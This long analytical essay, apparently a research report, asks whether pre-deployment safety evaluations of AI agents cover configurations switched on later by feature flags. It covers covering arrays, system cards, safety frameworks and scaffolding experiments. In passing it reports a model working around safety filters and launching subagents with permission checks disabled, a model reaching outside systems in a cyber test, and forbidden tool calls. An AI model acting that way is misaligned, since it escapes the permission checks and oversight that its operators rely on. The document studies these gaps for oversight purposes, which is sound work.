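DoorDash gives every flag an owner. A daily check finds stale flags and assigns each one as a task to the person who created it. The company estimates that cleaning up a flag manually takes one to two hours, because the flag's name, the code that looks up its value and the code that acts on it are usually in different files, and the tests also need changing.

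Chandratre and Datar's system gives most of this work to AI agents. One agent looks up the flag's current value in the live product and finds every place in the code that uses it. An engineer confirms the value. A second agent then removes the flag, runs the tests and submits the change for review. Of 50 cleanups, engineers accepted 31 without changes and 14 after minor revisions. In the other five, the agent removed most of the dead code but missed one or two functions in a long chain, and an engineer had to finish the cleanup. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the 50 changes.

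The average cleanup took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees. At that price, DoorDash could clear its backlog for about $8,000, plus the engineers' time to check the work. The trial covered one company and one programming language, and the agents attempted each flag only once. Another company might do worse, but the cost of removal is now a weak reason to keep stale flags.

The agent has to look up the flag's live value because the default in the code may differ. A tool that read only the code could remove the flag and keep the wrong behaviour.

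Older flag-removal tools work by matching patterns in code. Uber's Piranha finds if-statements that check a stale flag and simplifies them, and it generated changes for 1,381 stale flags at Uber. It did not suit DoorDash, where the link between a flag and its effects runs through several files and some flags hold text or numbers instead of on/off values.

Other remedies are meant to stop the build-up earlier. Kubernetes developers specify in a flag's definition the version in which it should be removed. Some teams follow a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which nobody can add a flag without removing an old one. Tërnava suggests such a rule for projects that gain five or more flags a month. Chromium keeps a list of the few flags that never expire, so that keeping them is at least a deliberate choice.

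Removing an on/off flag halves the number of possible configurations, so these remedies help evaluators too. But they are meant for flags that have lost their purpose. An undisclosed experiment that started last week would meet all these rules, because it has an owner, an expiry date and a current purpose.

### Flags as a safety tool

Flags also make products safer. Gradual rollouts limit how many users a bad change reaches, and remote switches let developers turn it off sooner.

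Releasing a change to a small share of users first can greatly reduce the harm it does. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a day, and a new behaviour causes a harmful action once in 1,000 requests. Releasing it to every user would cause about 1,000 harmful actions on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause about ten. Ten is still enough for the developer to notice, and those 10,000 real requests would be more varied than most tests the developer could run before release.

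Evidence that flags reduce faults in practice is thin. *How the Adoption of Feature Toggles Correlates with Branch Merges and Defects* (Prutchi, Campos Junior and Murta, 2021) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted flag software, starting from a set of 949. Combining different developers' work became easier. Projects' total time spent fixing defects rose, though Prutchi and colleagues could not confirm that flags were the cause. The study did not measure the harm each defect did before it was fixed, which gradual rollout and emergency shutdown should reduce.

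A gradual rollout limits harm only if someone measures it, and Anthropic's test of shorter plans did not measure whether users still caught the agent's mistakes. An emergency switch restores an earlier behaviour, which has to work with everything that has changed since. Knight's staff tried something similar when they uninstalled the new code, and made the losses worse. A developer who relies on an emergency switch therefore needs to test the product with the feature off as well as on, with the other flags at their current settings.

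### Covering a million configurations with eight tests

Twenty on/off flags have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. Nobody can test them all, but software testers can choose a smaller set of tests in which every combination of settings for any small group of flags appears at least once. Most complete configurations still go untested.

A set of tests with this property is a covering array. It is a table with a column for each flag and a row for each test. The array has strength *t* if, in any *t* columns, every possible combination of *t* settings appears in at least one row. An example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has four flags and strength 2. There are 16 possible configurations, but five of them contain every pair of settings:

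| Test | Flag A | Flag B | Flag C | Flag D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

For example, flags A and C are both off in test 1, only C is on in test 2, only A is on in test 4, and both are on in tests 3 and 5. The other five pairs of flags also appear in all four on/off combinations.

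For 20 flags, eight tests are enough. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and Lower Bounds for Binary Covering Arrays*, give a construction that amounts to this:

1. In test 1, turn every flag on.
2. For each flag, pick three of the other seven tests and turn the flag on in those three only. Never pick the same three tests for two flags.

Any two flags are both on in test 1. Each flag is also on in a different set of three of the other seven tests, so each of the two is on in some test where the other is off. Their two sets include at most six of the seven tests, so both flags are off in at least one. The eight tests therefore cover all four combinations of any two flags. There are 35 ways to choose three tests out of seven, so this works for up to 35 flags.

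Seven tests would be too few for 20 flags, because they can cover at most 15. Mathematicians proved in 1973 that the largest number of flags *m* tests can cover is the number of ways to choose ⌊*m*/2⌋ − 1 things from *m* − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Stronger arrays need surprisingly few extra tests. Covering every combination of three settings among 20 flags takes 18 tests. An array of that size has been known since the 1990s, and Hiess and Kampel (2025) were the first to rule out a smaller one, in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, with a computation that ran for almost 512 days. They also showed that 36 tests is the minimum for covering every combination of four settings among 18 flags. NIST notes that the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of flags, and that it has produced test sets for more than 2,000 flags. The number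 of values per flag affects the number of tests much more, and NIST advises keeping it below about ten.

A tester can cover every pair of experiment settings and still test almost none of the configurations that people use. Suppose a product has a million users and 20 independent experiments, each of which splits the users in half. There are then about a million possible configurations, or about one per user. Eight configurations are enough to cover every pair, but only about eight users would have any of them.

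A product is far easier to evaluate when its developer keeps experiments small or doesn't put any user in several at once. If each of the 20 flags is on for a random 1% of users, 81.8% of users have every flag off and 16.5% have exactly one on. Testing the product with every flag off, and then with each flag on by itself, takes 21 configurations and covers 98% of users.

### How many settings it takes to cause a fault

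Testing every pair of settings will miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings coincide, unless one of the tests happens to combine all three. Such faults are fairly rare in ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes an "interaction rule" that one or two factors cause most failures, and that all or nearly all failures involve at most six.

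*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares several systems and provides much of the evidence. In 15 years of medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the software faults, and no fault needed more than four conditions to trigger it. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs worked less well on NASA's spacecraft-planning software, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

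The figures probably make faults look simpler than they are. The medical result covers only 109 of 342 recalls because the other reports lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. Faults with complicated triggers are harder to describe, so they are more likely to be missing. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, NIST's summary of six studies, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". Studies that compared covering arrays with exhaustive testing are better evidence because they don't depend on what users happened to report. NIST says that in several of these studies, covering arrays found the same faults with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

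Knight Capital's failure needed only two conditions: the flag was on, and a server still had the old code. A test of all pairs would have included that combination if testers had listed "server with the old code" as a factor, but they would not have, because nobody at Knight knew such a server existed. Covering arrays include only the factors that testers have listed, so an outside evaluator using one needs the developer's full list of flags. This is one argument for requiring a register.

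### Adding randomness

Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time for the same input and settings, so one run per test is enough. An agent can handle a request safely 999 times and delete the wrong file on the next attempt. One clean run in each of eight configurations would be very little evidence that any of them is safe.

If an agent fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs that a product with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

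0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 runs for one configuration, and 24,000 for eight. The 18 configurations that cover every combination of three settings would need 54,000 runs. All 1,048,576 possible configurations would need over three billion.

Dividing 3,000 runs among the eight configurations, with 375 each, costs less but can miss a problem in one of them. If all the runs are clean, the *average* failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if one configuration fails 8 times in 1,000 and the other seven never fail, the tester has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing that each configuration's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 requires the larger total.

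The 24,000 runs give 95% confidence only for each configuration separately. For 95% confidence in all eight statements at once, a simple correction raises the number to about 5,070 runs each, or some 40,600 in total. These counts assume that no run fails, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still have a 91% chance of failing at least once in 24,000 runs. A tester who allows one failure in a configuration needs about 4,700 runs there instead of 3,000.

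A large developer could run this many tests. If each run took as much money and time as one of DoorDash's cleanups, 24,000 runs would cost about $115,000 and take 5,500 hours of agent time, which many agents working in parallel could finish in a day or two. Safety tests could take more or less of both, and someone has to judge whether each run was safe. The total also covers only one kind of task, and an agent that never deletes the wrong file in 3,000 coding tasks may still send a private document to the wrong person.

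### Why language models may not follow the pattern

The interaction rule comes from programs in which most settings are independent. In those programs, a flag affects only the code that checks it or uses its results, so two flags whose code shares no data cannot interact. But in an agent product, many flags change the text the model receives. The system prompt, tool descriptions and stored memory all go into the same input, and any part of it can influence the model's next action. A flag that shortens plans and a flag that adds an e-mail tool may be in unrelated files and still interact inside the model.

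Kuhn and colleagues also limited their result to software whose settings have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. Agent products often meet neither condition. A system prompt can be any text, and two wordings that a tester puts in the same category may have different effects. Because each step of an agent's loop affects the next, a fault may depend on what happened twenty steps earlier as well as on the flags.

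Covering arrays work best when a combination of settings either triggers a failure or doesn't, but each setting in an agent product might instead make harmful actions slightly more likely. Suppose the safest configuration fails once in 100,000 runs, and the worse setting of each of the 20 flags multiplies that rate by 1.3. Any two flags together raise the rate by at most 69%, which is too small an increase for any practical test to detect. With all 20 flags at their worse setting, the agent fails 1.9 times in 1,000 runs. If the worse setting is "on" for some flags and "off" for others, the eight tests may never include that configuration. On average, the tested configurations have ten flags at their worse setting, and a configuration with ten fails about 14 times in 100,000 runs. The tester would see a few failures in 24,000 runs and underestimate the worst-case rate by a factor of about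 14.

The pattern might still hold, because one dangerous permission or badly worded instruction could cause most serious failures, and tests of single flags and pairs would find those. There is little evidence either way. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, reports that earlier work in the field used covering arrays to produce varied test inputs, not to predict how combinations would affect a model's behaviour.

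A developer could test directly whether failures come from one or two flags or from larger combinations. Researchers can already measure how a change of scaffold affects a model's safety results, and the same kind of experiment would work for a handful of flags together. Six flags have only 64 configurations, so a developer could test them all. At 3,000 runs each, that is 192,000 runs, or about $920,000 at DoorDash's cost per run. If every failure traces back to one or two flags, the developer has some reason to trust a set of eight configurations that covers every pair of the product's other flags. If some failures need three or more flags, covering every pair would give false assurance.

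## Whether pre-deployment evaluations cover switched-off and partly released behaviour

Testing every pair of flags still leaves most complete configurations untested. Whether a safety result applies to them depends on how they compare with the configurations the developer did test. The argument for doubt has three premises:

1. An evaluation tests particular configurations.
2. Some users of the released product get other configurations.
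3. Behaviour that matters for safety depends on the configuration.
4. Therefore, a passed evaluation does not by itself show that the product in use is safe.

Developers do not have to test every configuration. If every tested configuration causes a given harm at an acceptable rate, so does any untested configuration that causes it no more often than one of the tested ones. A developer who relies on a passed evaluation needs a reason to believe that every untested configuration in use meets this condition.

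A developer can judge an evaluation by its coverage, the share of tasks, weighted by risk, that run in configurations the evaluation tested. Suppose 99% of an agent's tasks run in the tested configuration, and 1% run in an untested mode that lets the agent execute commands without asking. If a task in the untested mode is 50 times as likely to cause harm, coverage is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 50), or about 66%. Nobody knows the factor of 50 before testing the mode, so in practice coverage is an estimate.

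### What developers report about the tested configuration

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, treats the first premise as inherent to testing, because tests produce evidence under specified conditions and behaviour under other conditions "remains uncertain". Some differences between test conditions and the product are deliberate, since evaluators may relax safeguards to observe behaviour that the safeguards would suppress, whereas the product should run with them on.

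Anthropic reports much of what it tested in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. The two names refer to the same weights with different safety filters. Fable is for general use and has filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted organisations and has some of those filters relaxed. Anthropic undertakes to name the tested version in each section, and the card includes these details:

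| Part of the configuration | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final version unless the card states otherwise; for expert trials on weapons, generally an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards |
| System prompt | Harmful requests to the model, and to the model on claude.ai with that site's safety instructions |
| Tools | Web search and research tools in the weapons trials; separate tests for coding, computer use and web browsing of whether text the agent reads can hijack it |
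| Reasoning effort | Extended thinking in the weapons trials |
| Safety filters | Mythos to measure what the model can do, Fable to match what ordinary users get |

The labels are less exact than they appear in the table. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. The risk chapter's summary attributes all results to the final version of the model, but the details that follow include some from the earlier helpful-only version. A reader trying to repeat a test would have to ask which filters were on.

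Anthropic also uses "configuration" here to mean little more than the weights and the level of filtering, which leaves out Claude Code's permissions, memory and flags. Anthropic tested malicious use of Claude Code, but the card, which is more than 200 pages long, has no headings that mention feature flags, A/B tests or later product changes.

OpenAI has tried to bring its tests closer to real use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating deployment on internal Codex traffic. Real requests are likely to be more varied than invented ones. But if OpenAI's staff have different flags from its customers, as Anthropic's staff did in plan mode, the forecast is better evidence about the staff's configurations than about customers'.

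### How a product moves away from its system card

The history of Claude Fable 5, the previous version, supports the second premise. The product already used two models when it launched on June 9, 2026. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer when a filter caught a request, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

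Another safeguard, which limited how well Claude could help develop frontier language models, changed within two days. Anthropic warned in the first version of the system card that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion thread. The June 11 changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that Anthropic revised its description of the safeguard. In a fuller copy of the changelog, Anthropic explains that the safeguard now passed requests for this kind of help to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard. The changelog lists changes to the card's wording but no new test results.

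Two months later, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to stop rejecting harmless requests, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The looser filter may well be better for users, but a test of the June filter could not show how many dangerous requests the August filter would let through.

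These changes show that a developer can alter a product's safeguards within days. They all became public, so they were not hidden experimental modes, but no technical barrier would prevent a developer from trying a new filter on 1% of users without updating the system card.

Evidence for the third premise comes from Anthropic, which found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Deleting those instructions would be a one-line change. The choice of fallback model may matter too. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the older model that takes over when a filter triggers. If so, a developer could make the product safer or less safe by changing only where it sends blocked requests. The next section covers controlled experiments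 on scaffolds, which give a better idea of how large such effects can be.

### "Not tested" and "not disclosed as tested"

For many agent products, the public cannot tell whether the developer tested any configuration. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was publicly known about 30 agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and the Perplexity Comet browser. They started with 95 candidates and kept products that were publicly available, could do varied tasks with little supervision, and either attracted wide interest or came from a major company.

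Seven people filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stop, and at least one other person checked each entry. They worked from public documents and tried the interfaces where possible, but did not test how the agents behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields on safety (56%). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

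These numbers measure disclosure rather than testing. In the index, "None found" means that the researchers found nothing, while "None" means they confirmed that none existed. A company that tested its agent thoroughly but published nothing would count among the 25. The index therefore does not show that 25 agents went untested, although it is hard to see why so many companies would withhold good results.

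If a developer has already tested switched-off or partly released behaviour, it only has to publish the tests or show them to a regulator; otherwise, someone has to run them. An outsider who has only the public record can't tell which of these a product needs.

The index probably understates the problem for hidden experimental modes, because researchers working from public information cannot record undisclosed modes. But it describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and some developers have since published more about their agents. For example, the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has a chapter on agent safety.

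Experts broadly accept that test results can differ from behaviour in real use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes among its research priorities benchmarks that narrow the gap between an agent's measured and real-world reliability. "Validated deployment" is one of its ten principles for managing agents.

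### What starts a new review

A developer could close the gap by retesting whenever the configuration changes. Current safety frameworks mostly tie reviews to the model rather than its configuration. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and regular risk reports that cover its models collectively. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* describes a further review before a new model is used internally.

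In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out safeguards for three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment during external deployment. If OpenAI turns on a flag after release, the model remains in external deployment, so the change would not by itself trigger different safeguards.

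The most relevant rules are in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk. The framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

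| What starts the review | Would turning on a flag start it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a model | Only if the flag introduces a new model |
| OpenAI continues a frontier reinforcement learning run (its September proposal would require safety documentation first) | No, because turning on a flag involves no training |
| OpenAI believes the basis for accepting a model's risk is materially undermined | Only if someone at OpenAI judges that the flag has this effect |
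| OpenAI's six-monthly check on its most capable models | Not directly; the check could come months later |
| OpenAI's optional "light touch" evaluations | Possibly, if staff have reason to believe that the risk has materially changed |

A flag can therefore trigger a review under OpenAI's framework, for example when it turns on an integration that gives an agent access to e-mail. But someone has to notice that the change may be dangerous before a review can establish whether it is. An engineer who shortens a plan to save money has no obvious reason to contact the safety staff.

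The six-monthly check would not reliably catch what the engineer missed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A flag can make an agent delete files more readily without making it more capable, so the exception would apply. Another commitment in the framework is better suited to catching such changes. OpenAI undertakes to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. It could list settings there, such as "the agent asks before it runs commands", and treat any flag that changes one of them as a reason to reassess the risk.

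These are the published rules. Engineers at either company may have to get internal approval for every flag, and an outsider would not know.

### Testing the most powerful configuration

Developers can reply that they don't need to test each configuration if they test the most powerful one. They give the model every tool and remove its filters and any limit on how long it can reason. If it still cannot help someone build a weapon, a version with fewer tools and more filters cannot either.

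This is a good argument for dangerous capabilities. A capability test is meant to find out how much a skilled and determined user could get out of the product. Let *A* be the set of things such a user can try with the full version, and let *v*(*a*) be the harm that attempt *a* makes possible. The test estimates the maximum of *v* over *A*. In a restricted version the user has a smaller set *B* ⊆ *A*, and the maximum over *B* can't be higher than the maximum over *A*, so one test of the full version can show that thousands of restricted configurations are safe.

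Anthropic uses this approach for biological and chemical weapons. Refusals had lowered the model's scores on some tests, so Anthropic switched to the helpful-only version for the expert trials and the automated tests on known weapons.

The test gives an upper bound only if the tested version is the most powerful one. Removing safeguards can have side effects, and Anthropic suspects that some errors of scientific judgement are more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Problems with tools can also limit what testers achieve. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the next version's card in which teams in a 16-hour exercise reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to "specific product surfaces and tool use", not necessarily to the model. If a later flag fixed those problems, users could achieve more with the same weights.

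In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI aimed to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities before deployment. In its newer governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and ways of drawing out a model's abilities keep improving. For example, a test run in September with the best tools then available gives an upper bound for the configurations possible that month, but not for a background agent that gets new tools and longer running times in December.

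The argument also works only when the evaluation finds that the model can't do the harmful task. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It considers the remaining risk low because of its protections, which include real-time filters and controls on who gets an exemption from them. When a safety case relies on filters, the unfiltered model's capability is no longer a useful bound on the risk. The risk then depends on whether the filters are on and how strict they are, and a developer can change both with a flag.

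### Tendencies and permissions

Many safety tests measure what an agent tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it deletes the wrong file, ignores an instruction or claims to have finished a task it abandoned. The reasoning about maximums does not apply to these tests, because the model selects the action rather than a determined user. Giving the agent more tools may make a bad action more or less likely. For example, an agent without the proper tool for a job may improvise something riskier than an agent that has one.

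Some misbehaviour cannot occur in the most powerful configuration. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. The model did these things to complete the user's task, and together they made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. If testers had granted every permission and removed every filter, the model would have had nothing to work around, so a more restricted configuration can be more dangerous for this kind of behaviour.

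Anthropic's *Risk Report* warns that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. A flag that changes the system prompt or the available tools also changes the context.

Permissions affect how much damage a mistake does. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command once in 1,000 tasks, and a user who has to approve each command catches nine out of ten, so harm occurs once in 10,000 tasks. If a flag turns off the approval step, the rate rises tenfold even though the model behaves the same. A developer can guard against this by testing with approvals off, which also covers accidents in the version with approvals. Testing only with approvals on does not show that the version without them is safe.

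### Separate reviews and trivial flags

Developers can also reply that they review important new features separately, and there is good evidence of this for models. OpenAI released four publications in eleven weeks: the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a variant called GPT-6.1 Terra; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Some earlier reviews also covered agent products. In its 2025 announcement of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed Operator, which uses a web browser, and the research agent deep research among the releases for which it had published findings.

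All of these releases had a name and a launch date, but a hidden experimental mode has no public name or date, so published reviews are weak evidence about whether developers review such modes. A developer that reviews them internally could show the results to an evaluator without revealing the feature to competitors.

The last reply is that most flags are trivial, which is almost certainly true. DoorDash creates about 2,300 flags a month. If one flag in a hundred at an AI company of similar size affected safety, a small team could manage the 23 a month that needed examining. The developer would still have to identify them. It could sort flags by what they touch, and look more closely at every flag that changes the model, the system prompt, tools, permissions, memory, reasoning effort or filters. A new colour scheme would skip this review, but a change that made plans shorter would be examined,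 even though the engineer responsible might have called it trivial.

### The four cases

In Case A, 1% of users get shorter plans. The existing capability tests still apply, because an instruction to write less gives the user no new ability. But those tests don't measure whether people still catch the agent's mistakes, and running the model alone in a laboratory wouldn't either. The developer would need to give people long and short plans with known errors and count how many they catch. None of the published triggers clearly requires such a test.

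In Case B, the background agent is switched off for everyone. Coverage concerns the configurations in use, so the missing tests don't matter until the developer turns the flag on for the first user. The old capability results still hold at that point if the testers gave the model at least as much time and tools at least as powerful as the background agent has. But tests of an agent that waits for requests are weak evidence about what it does unprompted. OpenAI's trigger for riskier uses and integrations would plausibly apply, and a feature this large is more likely than a line of text to get its own review.

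In Case C, only staff receive the experimental system prompt. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on monitoring internal use, the developer may have a lot of evidence about a configuration that customers don't get. The developer can easily correct this by running the same tests with the prompt that customers get.

Current frameworks handle Case D, in which 5,000 users get a newly fine-tuned model, best. The weights have changed, so a test of the most powerful version of the old model no longer sets an upper limit on what the new one can do. OpenAI's framework lists both further training and the release of an updated model as possible reasons to re-evaluate, and its October cards show that it publishes reviews of updates. But the reassessment of risk depends on whether the training materially changed the model's capabilities, and fine-tuning could change the model's tendencies without changing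 its capabilities. The framework also does not define how many users must have a model before it counts as released. A developer could treat the 5,000 as an experiment and postpone the full evaluation until it had decided whether to keep the model.

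## How far a safety result carries to another configuration

A developer who tests one configuration and releases another assumes that the result carries over. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the test's external validity, which is how well its results hold under conditions of use, and its construct validity, which is how well it measures what it claims to measure.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked them for data they should not access. The score was the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 scored 73% when its system prompt ended with an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and 16% when the prompt ended by encouraging it to call tools proactively. The 73% score is therefore a poor guide to how the model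 would behave in a product whose prompt encourages tool use.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show the problem of construct validity. With neither instruction, the model scored 80%, while the other five models scored between 21% and 33%. But Claude called no tools in 74% of its runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, all six models scored between 11% and 24%. Claude's original score therefore mostly measured reluctance to use tools rather than respect for the rules.

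A safety result can also depend on how the answers are scored. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one model to judge other models' answers and tried 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The judge counted between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on which instructions it was given.

### *Safety Under Scaffolding*

Another experiment tested whether safety scores for a bare model still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same 2,617 questions under four conditions and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Gringras set the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

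The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. An Anthropic question set tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing safe ones.

In the direct condition, the model received the question and answered it. The other three conditions used scaffolds:

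- ReAct: the model could reason and call tools in a loop, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call, and combined the results.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under multi-agent and 68.6% under map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered it by 0.8 points, well within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter.

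The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Direct: safe answers | ReAct: change in points | Multi-agent: change in points | Map-reduce: change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
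| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Part of the map-reduce drop comes from how the scaffold splits the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and splitting a question usually removes the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of the options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the parts. Without the options, those calls were answering an open question. The final call received the original options again and had to fit the partial answers to them.

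Gringras then put the options back into every call for 200 questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, and none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so restoring them may not explain the whole recovery.

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised safety scores by about 5 to 20 points: from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias, from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness, and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps include differences in scoring. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences in measurement rather than in the models' underlying safety.

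Few users give an agent multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3 points are a poor estimate of how much less safe a real product would become. The mechanism is more worrying, because a coding agent that hands parts of a task to subagents could lose a user's warning not to touch the live database, just as map-reduce lost the answer options.

The study has other limits. The models date from February 2026, and none of their tools could do any damage. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowers the score by 5.6 points when that model is excluded.

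### Why small averages can hide large effects

Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models rose by only 0.4 points. A developer who relied on that average would misjudge the change by about 17 points for Opus 4.6 and 18 for Llama 4.

A scaffold can change how safely individual models answer even when its average effect across them is zero. Suppose model A gives safe answers 60% of the time without the scaffold and 40% with it, while model B goes from 40% to 60%. The average is 50% in both conditions, but each model's rate has changed by 20 percentage points.

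Cancellation is one reason why the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The other reason is that individual answers vary far more than the averages for the four conditions. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and about 74% were safe, so the total variance is about 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The condition averages differ from their overall mean by 2.3, 1.5, 1.4 and −5.1 points. The mean of the squared differences is about 0.0009, just under 0.5% of 0.19. Even a seven-point fall in one condition therefore explains little of the variance. In the example with models A and B, the scaffold's separate effects on the two models explain only 4% of the variance, although both models changed dramatically.

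The other two scaffolds also produced double-digit changes, although their average effects were near zero. The multi-agent scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's score on the bias questions by 11.9 points. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points between its best and worst conditions.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score could compare models. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that models would better keep their relative positions under other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are consistent with a combined score that is anywhere from useless to very good for comparing models. The calculation used only five models, which partly explains the wide interval. This uncertainty is a reason to report results for each model and configuration separately, but it does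 not prove that combined scores are unreliable.

### Changing the system prompt

Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment is closer to what a feature flag does, because they changed only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt. They crossed three versions of the ending with six models, two ways of phrasing the request and three levels of monitoring, which gave 17,420 usable runs. The scores for runs that asked for forbidden data were:

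| Model | No added text | "Check authorisation" text | "Use tools proactively" text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
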